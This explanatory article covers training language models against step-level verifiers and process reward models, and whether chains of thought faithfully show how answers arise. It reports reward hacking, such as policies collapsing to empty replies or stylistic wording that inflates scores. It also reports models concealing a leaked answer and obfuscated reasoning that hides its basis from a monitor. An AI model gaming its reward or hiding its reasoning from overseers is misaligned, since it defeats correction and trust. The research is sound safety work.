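# Training language models against step-level verifiers: when reasoning passes the checks but hides its basis

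## How step-level verifiers work and how models are trained against them

A step-level verifier is a program or model that scores the individual steps of a language model's written reasoning, or checks how those steps depend on one another. Researchers first built such verifiers for mathematics, where a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss. Later versions handle legal, medical and scientific questions. A verifier can be used only to find mistakes, or it can also supply the reward in training. Training then changes the model in whatever way raises the verifier's scores, which may differ from what its builders intended.

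A chain of thought, or chain, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the probabilities depend on the question and everything the model has written so far.

### Reinforcement learning on groups of chains

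In each round of reinforcement learning, the language model generates several chains of reasoning for the same question, a reward function scores each one, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring chains more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. Training does not provide a correct chain for the model to copy. The simplest reward is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. It is 1 if that answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not.

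To decide what counts as "better", the optimiser needs a baseline. Older systems trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and used the average reward of the group instead, in a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Each chain's advantage is its reward relative to its siblings:

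A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in chain i receives the advantage A_i, and a positive advantage raises the token's probability. To keep updates small, training caps how much an update can gain by changing any one token's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the policy writes four chains and only one reaches the right answer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful chain gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. With two right and two wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the numerators and the standard deviation are all zero. The division is then undefined, but *Where Groups Split* (2026) points out that removing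 it does not help, because the advantages are still zero. Only the drift penalty then acts on the group, "even if every response is unsafe", as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) puts it. For right-or-wrong rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the general rule that the strength of a question's learning signal is exactly the standard deviation of its group's rewards, which is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous one.

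One remedy is to discard unanimous groups and draw new ones. Another is to use a step-level verifier, which can rank chains that share the same outcome. If a verifier scores four chains that all reach the right answer at 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update then depends only on the verifier, because the chains' outcomes are identical. Scores of 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68 would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation scales any spread to the same size. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this effect as extra weight for questions whose answers vary little. Rounding noise in the verifier's scores can therefore affect the policy as much as a real difference in quality.

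### Process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) is a step-level verifier that has learned its scoring from examples. It gives step i a number, often between 0 and 1, that depends on the question and on the chain up to and including that step:

r_i = PRM(question, steps 1 to i)

A PRM's score for a step doesn't depend on later steps, so it can score a chain that the policy has not finished. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole response. Most PRMs are language models. Some replace the next-token prediction layer with one that outputs a single number. Others write a critique that ends in a verdict, which a program converts to a score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected comparisons in which the models that write critiques were usually better at picking out good answers but used more compute per check.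 Getting one score for the whole chain from a PRM also requires a rule for combining the r_i, such as taking the lowest.

Process supervision, or feedback on steps, goes back to two papers. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared it with feedback on answers, using grade-school problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained a PRM on human labels for the steps of competition-level solutions. Researchers later used their label set, PRM800K, to train newer verifiers.

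A PRM's score estimates whatever its training labels measured, often the chance that a solution will reach the right answer from a given step. To label a step, the builder cuts the chain off after it, has a model complete the solution several times, and records the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the label is 0.75. This procedure needs problems with known answers but no human annotators.

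The other common target is the location of the first error. A person can find it by reading the solution line by line. OmegaPRM, a method for producing PRM training data, finds it by binary search. If completions from the midpoint of a chain can still reach the correct answer, the search moves to the later half, and otherwise to the earlier half. A chain of sixteen steps takes about four tests. ProcessBench, a test set for verifiers, measures how well they find the first wrong step.

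These targets can differ for the same step. A true statement that leads nowhere contains no error, but the chance of success after it may be poor. Liu and colleagues make this point when they separate labels for "value" from labels for "correctness". In principle, a step can also contain an error but leave the chance of success high, because the model usually notices and repairs that kind of slip. A PRM trained on success rates therefore measures how likely the model that wrote the completions is to succeed from that point, which is only loosely related to whether the last step follows.

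*DeepSeekMath* also describes a way to use step scores in GRPO. The PRM scores every step of every chain in the group, and the optimiser normalises each score using the mean and standard deviation of all these scores. Each token then receives the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If a three-step chain has normalised scores of +0.5, −1.0 and +0.2, tokens in the first step receive −0.3, those in the second −0.8 and those in the third +0.2. The policy becomes less likely to write the first step, although the PRM rated it above average, because the later scores add up to −0.8.

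### Checking each step against its premises

A PRM reads the whole chain so far, much of which may be irrelevant to the current step. A structural checker first identifies which earlier statements a step depends on, then tests whether the step follows from them. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) describe one that uses off-the-shelf language models. They define a step's premises as a set of earlier statements that is sufficient to verify the step, but would not be if any statement were removed. The question itself counts as Step 0. A premise graph links each step to its premises and has no loops, because a step can depend only on earlier statements. A chain with these links is called a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC.

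First, a language model receives the question, the chain so far and the next step, and lists the step's premises. (Checking each pair of steps separately takes more computation and worked worse, because the models began to count indirect dependencies as premises.) In the arithmetic test, the model sees only the step and checks it for miscalculations. In the logic test, it sees the step, the question and the listed premises, and judges whether the step follows, assuming the premises are true. A step that fails either test has a native error. Finally, a program traverses the graph to find steps that passed both tests but rest on a faulty premise. Mukherjee and colleagues call these accumulation errors.

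To illustrate the procedure, suppose a baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls, sells every roll for 2 dollars, and has bought 5 bags of flour at 8 dollars each. A model is asked how much money is left after paying for the flour. It writes four steps and answers 84, but the correct answer is 104.

| Step | Premises | Arithmetic test | Logic test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 6 × 12 = 62 rolls | Question | Fails: the product is 72 | Either result; one failure is enough | Native error |
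| 2. 5 × 8 = 40 dollars for flour | Question | Passes | Passes | Correct |
| 3. 62 × 2 = 124 dollars of sales | Question, step 1 | Passes | Passes | Accumulation error |
| 4. 124 − 40 = 84 dollars left | Steps 2 and 3 | Passes | Passes | Accumulation error |

Step 3 contains no mistake of its own. Multiplying rolls by price is the right operation and 62 times 2 is 124, so only the traversal exposes the problem. Step 4 has the same problem, because step 3 no longer counts as correct. Step 2 still counts as correct, since its only premise is the question. Labeling only the first error would mean stopping at step 1 and leaving the flour calculation unjudged. Mukherjee and colleagues note that earlier work discarded everything after the first mistake.

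To measure the gain, the researchers assembled 607 chains from four mathematics datasets, with labels from OpenAI's o1-preview model. They checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with five error labels and four premise labels, so the labels are good but imperfect. On grade-school problems with wrong final answers, Llama 3.1 70B identified 12% of accumulation errors when given the full chain as context and 58% with the PARC procedure, while GPT-4o went from 13% to 45%. The procedure also raised more false alarms. In those same chains, Llama 3.1 70B recognised 97% of the correct steps with the full context but 89% with premises only. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 92% to 65% accuracy on chains with right final answers. False alarms mean some extra rereading for a proofreader, but they penalise sound reasoning when the verifier's output is used as a training reward.

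PARC still relies on a language model to judge whether a step follows. In *VERICOT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) use a solver for that judgement instead. In their system, VeriCoT, a language model translates each step into a formula of first-order logic, a formal language for statements about all or some members of a class. Z3, a program that tests whether one set of formulas implies another, then checks the new formula against those already established. If the established formulas imply the step, it is accepted. If they imply its negation, the step is a *contradiction*. If they imply neither, the language model proposes further premises from the question, a supplied document or common sense, and Z3 tests again. If no suitable premise makes the step follow, it is *ungrounded*. A step that the model cannot translate after several attempts is *untranslatable*. These three verdicts apply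 to single steps, whereas a whole chain is *valid* if one consistent set of premises implies every step.

In Feng and colleagues' running example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" does not follow from his birth year until the model adds the common-sense premise that age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Concluding that Charlie does not qualify would be a contradiction. If the document lacked the benefits rule, the step that states the rule would be ungrounded. Feng and colleagues also give "at most 15" as an inconsistent step. This looks like a mistake, because being at most 18 does not rule out being at most 15. By their own definitions, the step is ungrounded unless another premise sets a minimum age.

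VeriCoT validated only 45% of chains on ProofWriter (logic puzzles), 25% on BioASQ (biomedical questions) and 15% on SARA (tax law). Among the chains that passed, 94%, 84% and 87% had the right final answer, compared with 76%, 81% and 80% of all chains, so a pass is informative on the puzzles but barely so on the biomedical questions. When Feng and colleagues switched off premise generation, the pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%, so nearly every pass depends on premises that a language model supplied. The solver's part is rigorous, but the translation and the premises are not, although a second language model can check for premises that the source does not support or that no reader would accept.

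A verifier can use a graph of the reasoning without testing validity, which is whether each step follows from its premises. *LCoT-GV* (Jaulmes and Alam, 2026) links the steps of long chains by entailment and contradiction, then trains a network on those graphs to predict whether the final answer is correct. The network averages 77% accuracy on data balanced between right and wrong answers. A classifier that used only the length of the chain reached 66% and 67% on chains from the two models for which the paper reports it. Such a network learns something closer to the chance of a correct answer than to validity. PARC and VeriCoT do test validity, but they do not test faithfulness, which is whether the chain reflects what actually produced the answer.

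### Measuring, selecting and rewarding

A step-level verifier can be used in three ways, which differ greatly in how much they exploit its flaws. One is measurement, in which a researcher runs the verifier over a model's chains of thought and records the results. This doesn't change the model, so the verifier's errors affect only the measurements. Researchers can estimate the size of these errors by comparing the verifier with human judgement. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this purpose, in which annotators judged logic separately from fact. For example, a chain that overstates Texas's population and concludes that Texas has more people than California makes a false claim but a correct inference. Five people labelled each item, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.46 for logic and 0.49 for facts on a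 scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Jacovi and colleagues set aside 18% of the chains as too contested to serve as a test. Part of any verifier's apparent error is therefore disagreement among people about which inferences are valid.

In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N finished chains and the verifier picks the one with the highest score. This can recover a correct answer that the policy produces too rarely to win a majority vote. It can also pick a bad chain that the verifier overrates, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. But selection leaves the policy unchanged, so the verifier can choose only from chains the policy already writes. If one chain in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring, a pool of 16 will contain such a chain about once in 600 questions.

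Using the verifier's scores as a training reward removes that limit. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 chains for each, or about nine million chains in one pass. At the same rate of one in 10,000, the exploiting chain would appear roughly 900 times, and whenever it scored above its group's average, the update would make it more common in the next round. Filtering chains with a verifier and then fine-tuning the model on those that pass is also a form of rewarding, since it changes the weights to favor chains the verifier accepts.

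The evidence Liu and colleagues review is consistent with this. PRMs often beat outcome reward models at choosing among finished solutions to multi-step problems when reliable step-level scores are available. The advantage is much less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better and training against PRMs can lead to severe reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

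## Why a chain that passes every check may not show how the answer was reached

Even a structural checker that never made a mistake about whether a step follows would establish only validity, because it reads only the question and the chain. Faithfulness also depends on the answer's basis, meaning the information and computation that produced it. Two answers with different bases can come with the same chain, and the checker would have to return the same result for both.

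*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) distinguishes several things people expect of a chain. Its steps should be causally relevant, so a step fails if the model gives the same answer after someone replaces that step with its negation. The chain should be complete enough for a reader to understand or predict the model's behaviour. It should also be sound by the standards of its field, such as logic or law. Step-level verifiers test soundness. A chain can be sound without being relevant or complete, just as a person can give a good argument for a decision they made from an ulterior motive.

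### A correct derivation from a leaked answer

Take a problem from MATH, a set of competition questions: find the area enclosed by x² + y² − 7 = 2y − 8x + 1. Suppose the prompt also contains a note that the answer is 25π. The model writes four steps:

1. Collecting terms gives x² + 8x + y² − 2y = 8.
2. Completing both squares gives (x + 4)² + (y − 1)² = 25.
3. This is a circle with radius 5.
4. Its area is π × 5² = 25π.

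Each step follows from the one before, so a premise-graph check such as PARC should find no errors. Suppose a researcher changes the 25 in step 2 to 36, deletes steps 3 and 4, and lets the model continue. If the model works from the written equation, it will find a radius of 6 and answer 36π. If it takes its answer from the note, it will still answer 25π despite the edit. In that case, the original derivation was correct but played no part in producing the answer.

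A more accurate checker would not help, since the original text is the same in both cases. If the checker read the note, it could detect that the model had a leaked answer, but not whether the model used it. If the model had memorised the answer during training, there would be no note.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, ran this problem on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model. They told it that an expert had given the answer as exactly 25π and that it must not mention this. The model wrote a valid derivation with the same premise graph as before, a simple line from step 1 to the answer. Instead of editing the steps, the researchers computed a score from the model's token probabilities. They call the answer's premises among the written steps its support, which here is step 4 alone. The score is:

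unfaithfulness = D1 / (D1 + D2)

D1 is how much the answer's probabilities change when the model loses every earlier step except the support. D2 is how much they change again when it loses the support too. For the circle problem, the score rose from almost 0 without the note to 0.125 with it. Average scores rose less, from 0.031 to 0.050 on MATH, from 0.029 to 0.062 on the harder Omni-MATH-2, and from 0.055 to 0.077 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

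This is indirect evidence that the model used the note. The question stays in the model's context in every comparison, so neither D1 nor D2 measures the effect of the note itself. A note that makes the answer predictable without any steps can also raise the score just by shrinking D2.

### Two definitions of faithfulness

A much smaller task makes it possible to measure directly whether an answer comes from the written step. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on chains with a prompt, one written step and an answer:

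a × b − c → d − c → o

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so results outside the range 0 to 96 wrap around. For the prompt 2 × 9 − 19, the correct step is 18 − 19 and the correct answer is 96, because −1 wraps around to 96.

*Consistency-based faithfulness* requires the written step and the answer to match the correct chain for every prompt. An observer can check this from the text, so it amounts to validity plus a right answer. *Intervention-based faithfulness* depends on what the model does when someone replaces the written step, for example by changing the 18 to 50. In stepwise reasoning, the answer depends only on the written step, so it becomes 50 − 19 = 31, whereas in skip-step reasoning it depends only on the prompt and stays at 96. A model is perfectly faithful by this definition if it always reasons stepwise and writes the correct step.

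A model that meets the intervention-based definition also meets the consistency-based one, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a skip-step model that writes "18 − 19" and then "96" has produced a flawless chain, but it meets only the consistency-based definition. But the consistency-based definition also counts a chain as unfaithful if the model writes a wrong step and actually computes its answer from it.

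Wang and colleagues trained their models from scratch on two million chains by next-token prediction. They corrupted some of the data, replacing a or b in the prompt with a random number at one rate and d in the written step at another. The final answer was always the one from the uncorrupted chain. Either the prompt or the written step could therefore be the better predictor of the answer, and errors in the written step favored skipping it.

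The researchers measured skipping by replacing d with a random number and counting how often the model's most probable answer stayed the same. With little noise in the written steps, it almost never did. Once this noise passed a threshold, which depended on how noisy the prompts were, the rate rose sharply. Models trained on clean data also reasoned stepwise, although skipping the step would have fitted that data equally well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training favoring simple rules, since getting the answer takes one operation from the written step but two from the prompt. When they used prompts with three operations and a smaller modulus, it took more noise for the models to begin skipping.

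The same model can also change how it reasons as training continues. With noise in 1% of prompts and 10% of written steps, a model first learned to reason stepwise. It then entered a mixed phase, in which it spread its probability almost evenly over all answers whenever the prompt and the step disagreed. Finally, it began to skip the step. When both noise rates were 10%, the model stayed in the mixed phase. Wang and colleagues conclude that prolonged training of this kind may reduce faithfulness.

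The study used tiny models that write a single step, and it did not use reinforcement learning. But it shows that ordinary training can produce answers that do not depend on the step written before them, even when nothing rewards concealment. It also gives a reason to expect some benefit from verifiers, since removing wrong steps from the training data in this task would make the written step a better predictor of the answer and so favour stepwise reasoning. A further experiment, on prompts that allow shortcuts, is hard to use because the paper's text and a figure caption give opposite directions for the result.

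### Intervention tests and what can confound them

Researchers test full-size language models in a similar way, by altering, deleting or replacing part of a chain and checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early tests on Claude models that cut chains short, added mistakes to intermediate steps or paraphrased the text. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning, so if the answer changes, it depends partly on the wording.

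*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful chains, where the prompt influences the answer through the written reasoning, from unfaithful ones, where the prompt influences the answer directly. The paper calls a chain necessary if perturbing it changes the answer. Showing that a chain leads to the answer is not enough to establish faithfulness, because a model that answers straight from the prompt can also write such a chain.

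If the answer does not change, the model may have ignored the edit or noticed the mistake and repaired it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates these cases by inserting errors into chains and letting the models continue. Some continuations bypassed the error without mentioning it, and some carried it through to a wrong answer. In 27%, the model corrected the error in the text. The paper treats any recovery of the right answer as a sign that the written chain did not determine the output. That seems too strong for corrections, because the answer may then depend on the repaired text. In the circle example, a model that answers 25π after the edit might have copied the note or returned to step 1 and completed the squares again.

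The answer may also stay the same because the edit missed the steps it depends on. If a researcher changes step 2 but leaves steps 3 and 4 in place, the model can read the radius from step 3. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by corrupting one step and removing all the later ones, but the model then answers from a shorter chain than the one it wrote.

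If the answer changes after an edit to the chain, the result is also ambiguous, since any strange edit might disrupt the model. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) therefore pairs each edit with a placebo, a change that preserves the meaning and so should not change the answer. It also computes what the new answer should be after the real edit. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) computes the expected answer from records of Python programs running, where every change to a variable has exactly one correct consequence. Checking whether the model gives the expected answer is much more informative than checking only whether its answer changed.

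The choice of which chains to test can also affect the results. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* follows the common practice of testing only chains with correct final answers, to separate poor reasoning from failure at the task. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* treats this practice as a selection problem and also tests chains with wrong answers. For example, a sample limited to correct answers may over-represent questions the model could have answered without a chain.

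Given all these choices, it is not surprising that measures of faithfulness disagree. *Lie to Me* cites work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which different measures gave divergent results on the same data. A well-designed test can still give good evidence that an answer depended on a particular step, but it cannot rule out that the answer also depended on something the chain left out.

### Whether unfaithful chains give wrong answers

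If unfaithful chains usually ended in wrong answers, an outcome reward would discourage them without any special test. Liu, Zhang and Lei looked for a link between unfaithful chains and wrong answers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3-4B, Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. All four answered questions from MATH and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the two Qwen models also answered questions from Omni-MATH-2, which gave ten combinations of model and dataset.

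The difference was measured with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher unfaithfulness score than a randomly chosen right one, minus the probability of the reverse. It is 0 if neither group tends to score higher and 1 if every wrong answer scores higher than every right one.

| Score | Range of Cliff's delta | Combinations where wrong answers scored higher |
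|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | −0.124 to 0.253 | 6 of 10 |
| Whole chain | −0.249 to 0.216 | 7 of 10 |

Liu, Zhang and Lei conclude that unfaithfulness has no consistent association with correctness. The largest positive value, 0.253, means that the wrong answer would have the higher score in about 63% of pairs if there were no ties. In the whole-chain scores, however, all six values on the two mathematics datasets are positive, between 0.14 and 0.22, and the three negative values all come from 2WikiMultiHopQA. So an outcome reward might slightly discourage unfaithful chains in mathematics, but far too weakly to rely on.

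People who label chains by reading them find a stronger link between faithfulness and correct answers. For *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 chains from four models on questions of logic, fact, mathematics and biology. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful and discussed the cases they disagreed about. They labelled 23% of the chains with right answers unfaithful (185 of 790), compared with 52% of those with wrong answers (204 of 393).

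Part of the explanation is probably what the experts counted as unfaithful. Shen and colleagues divide the unfaithful cases into *post-hoc reasoning* (about 42%), in which the steps justify an answer the model had already reached, and *spurious reasoning chains* (about 58%), in which the steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer. Signs of a spurious chain include gaps and contradictions, which also count against a chain's validity and might well lead to a wrong answer.

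Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning directly, so they use visible signs instead. The most common were step skipping, at 24% of cases, and selective explanation, at 20%. This method works only when unfaithfulness leaves a trace in the text. An annotator who saw the leaked-answer derivation without the note would have no reason to call it unfaithful. The experts' high agreement shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but it can't show that the labels match what happened inside the models.

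The benchmark compares eleven detection methods, including a random baseline, by their F1 scores. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and is 100 for a perfect detector. Two of the methods ask a language model to judge the text. Step-Judge looks for errors in individual steps, much as a step-level verifier does, while Faithful-Judge assesses whether the whole chain is faithful.

Faithful-Judge did better than Step-Judge in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. On the biology questions, for example, it scored 79.2 for chains from Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 69.2 for Step-Judge. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that finding errors is a poor substitute for judging faithfulness, since a model can expose its real reasoning and still be wrong. But Faithful-Judge was far from reliable on one of the stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it scored only 42 to 55. The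 comparison also favored it, because the labels came from people reading the text.

Intervention tests worked best when an edit changed a step that mattered to the answer. Adding mistakes scored 66.7 on Llama's answers to algebra problems, where each step usually depends on the previous one. The same method was often weaker on factual and biological questions, where many edits changed something peripheral and left the answer unchanged.

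### When the model needs its written steps

The leaked-answer example may not extend to problems that a model cannot solve without writing out its reasoning, because its answer will then depend on what it wrote. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two works from 2025, by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, for the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. The results of Wang and colleagues fit this, since their models relied more on the written step when working directly from the prompt was harder.

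*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) compared models' direct answers with their answers after a chain. It used small models from three families, with seven or eight billion parameters.

| Model | Algebra problems, direct | Algebra problems, with chain | Commonsense questions, direct | Commonsense questions, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22% | 34% | 71% | 69% |
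| Llama3-8B | 29% | 48% | 71% | 74% |
| OLMo2-7B | 24% | 53% | 62% | 77% |

All three models gained a lot from writing out the algebra. The gains on commonsense questions were less consistent, and Mistral-7B did slightly worse. Wan and colleagues also estimated how strongly each model favoured an answer before it wrote anything. When Mistral-7B began with a strong preference on the commonsense questions, its chains were shorter, gave less justification for rejecting the alternatives and more often supported the original choice. These are correlations, but they suggest that in such cases the chain is more a result of the answer than its cause.

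So the reply is right about an important class of problems, and a verifier's approval is stronger evidence of faithfulness there. But difficulty does not guarantee faithfulness. Shen and colleagues labelled 38% of chains on hard logic questions unfaithful, compared with 18% on easy ones, although some of that difference may reflect gaps and contradictions in the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites a 2026 paper by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" chains, in which the model keeps writing long after its answer is settled.

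Whether a model needs written steps also depends on what other information it has. If the answer has leaked, the model can answer even the hardest problem without a valid derivation. Without a leak, the model still needs to write out only the work it cannot do otherwise. It might need to write out the algebra but omit the hint it used to choose a method.

### Three failures that look like success

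A verifier can approve a chain that misleads its reader in three ways.

| Failure | What the text contains | Where the problem lies | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound steps pass | An error that the verifier misses | The verifier's judgement of validity | A better verifier or a careful human reader |
| Sound steps pass but were not the basis | A valid argument | The link between the argument and the answer | An intervention test or evidence from inside the model |
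| Training has removed the basis from the text | An acceptable chain that no longer mentions what the answer rests on | The effect of the reward on what the model writes | A comparison with earlier versions of the model, or tests of its behaviour |

If the baker's chain from the earlier example had passed with its claim that 6 × 12 = 62, the verifier would have accepted an unsound step. In the circle derivation, the steps were sound but were not the basis for the answer. The remaining failure could arise if the model at first wrote "the note says 25π, so I will work towards that" and a verifier gave this sentence a low score. Training could then teach the model to stop using the note, or to keep using it without mentioning it. The second outcome would be obfuscated reasoning, in which the chain looks acceptable to a monitor while the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect continues.

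The final chain might then match the circle derivation word for word. But here the model used to disclose its basis, so a reader of the earlier chains could have seen it.

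## What policies learn when a process reward model is the reward

When a PRM's scores are the reward, what the policy learns depends partly on what the PRM fails to detect and partly on the rule that turns its step scores into a reward for the whole chain.

### How the combination rule shapes the exploit

Suppose a PRM scores the four steps of a chain 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. The policy could pad this chain with four trivial steps that score 0.99 each, for example by restating the question. Or it could replace the chain with a single empty step, such as "Let's begin", that also scores 0.99.

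| Rule | Original chain | Four trivial steps added at the end | One empty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.895 | 0.99 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sum | 3.20 | 7.16 | 0.99 |

Under every rule, at least one of the two tricks scores higher than the original chain. Padding doesn't raise the minimum, because the weakest step still scores 0.6, but the empty step beats the whole chain because it has no weak step to lower its score. The product has the same problem. Padding raises the mean to 0.895, even though the weak step is no better. The sum is the only rule that ranks the empty step last, but it rewards padding the most.

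The choice of rule for combining step scores also depends on what the PRM's scores mean. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied two open PRMs for mathematics. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of success at each step, so they used the last step's score, which reflects the whole chain. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so they used the minimum score across the steps.

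The rule for assigning credit to steps can determine how soon training fails. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against their own process reward model (PRM). When each step's credit was the sum of its own score and all later ones, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The PRM gave higher scores to steps that planned a solution than to steps that carried it out, and summing the scores widened this gap until the policy only planned.

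Cheng and colleagues then gave every step up to the lowest-scoring one that step's score, and gave later steps no credit. Training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, but at step 270 accuracy dropped sharply while the PRM's reward kept rising. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. A PRM scores each step without access to later ones, so it cannot distinguish a harmless opening from a complete response. The same failure occurred in all their experiments that used this rule with the PRM alone.

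The choice of baseline also affects what the policy learns. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the group's average step reward at every step, which penalizes a chain more the more steps it has. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one very long step. A baseline computed over tokens avoided this.

### How two PRMs react to edited chains

Tiwari and colleagues first tested the PRMs without training anything against them. They used GPT-4o to make eight kinds of edit to ProcessBench chains or their questions. Four kinds kept the meaning, so the score should not change. The other four removed the question, made it no longer match the chain, or added a false assumption, so the score should drop. The table gives the average change in score for the 7B version of each PRM.

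| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in wording had little effect on either PRM's scores, but both PRMs were less consistent in scoring changes in logic. Skywork's scores barely changed when the reasoning contained false assumptions. Qwen penalised false assumptions heavily on average, but a substantial number of the corrupted chains kept high scores. The paper contradicts itself on unrelated questions. According to its text, Skywork reliably caught the mismatch, with drops clustering around 0.8, and Qwen mostly missed it, yet the paper's averages show a larger drop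 for Qwen.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are fluency detectors, not reasoning verifiers. That seems too strong for Qwen, whose score fell by 0.85 when the numbers no longer matched. But Qwen's score hardly changed when the question was removed, which suggests that the score depends mostly on whether a chain contains errors and little on whether it answers anything. The researchers also used the PRMs' gradients to search for token strings that inflate the scores of flawed chains, which worked well on a small PRM and poorly on two larger ones.

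### Training against the same PRMs

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model. The questions came from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with 30 hard problems a year. The researchers recorded accuracy but used only the PRM's score as the reward.

With the 1.5B version of Skywork as the reward, the policy learned to write elaborate mathematics that was usually wrong. The average reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%.

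With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy's entire response to every problem was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This is the empty step from the invented example. It contains no mathematical claim, so a PRM that looks for errors finds none and scores it highly. Because the reward is the minimum step score and the response has only one step, that high score becomes the reward. The policy cannot easily recover under GRPO, because a group of identical chains provides no learning signal and only the drift penalty still pulls the policy towards its old behaviour.

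Judging by the average drops, the Qwen PRM was better at catching false assumptions and mismatched numbers, yet training against it led to the more complete collapse. The edited chains all contained several steps of mathematics, so the tests did not show how the PRM would score a response with none. A test on a fixed set of chains can find only the flaws that those chains exercise, whereas training rewards the policy for exploiting others.

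### The rephrasing test

The policy in the Skywork run kept writing mathematics, so its reward could have risen because its reasoning improved without yet reaching right answers, or because it found wording that the PRM scores highly. To separate these explanations, Tiwari and colleagues took the trained policy's chains on the 2025 AIME problems, which it had not trained on, and had them reworded without changing the mathematics.

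| Chains | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, chains reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395. Rewording that left the mathematics unchanged removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part to style, because a gain from better mathematics should have survived the rewording.

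Rewording ordinary chains lowered scores by only 0.02 on average in the earlier tests, so the drop of 0.169 is probably not just the usual effect of rewording. The comparison is loose because those tests used the larger Skywork model and different chains. Still, it suggests that a PRM can give ordinary chains about the same score however they are worded, yet reward the unusual wording that a policy learns by training against it.

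The 43% figure may understate the share of the gain that had nothing to do with sound reasoning, because rewording leaves some superficial features in place, such as the order of the steps and the number of formulas, and accuracy stayed near zero throughout the run. It could also overstate that share if rewording introduced mistakes into difficult mathematics. The figure applies only to Skywork, since the chains from the Qwen run had no mathematics to preserve.

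### Exploits in other reward designs

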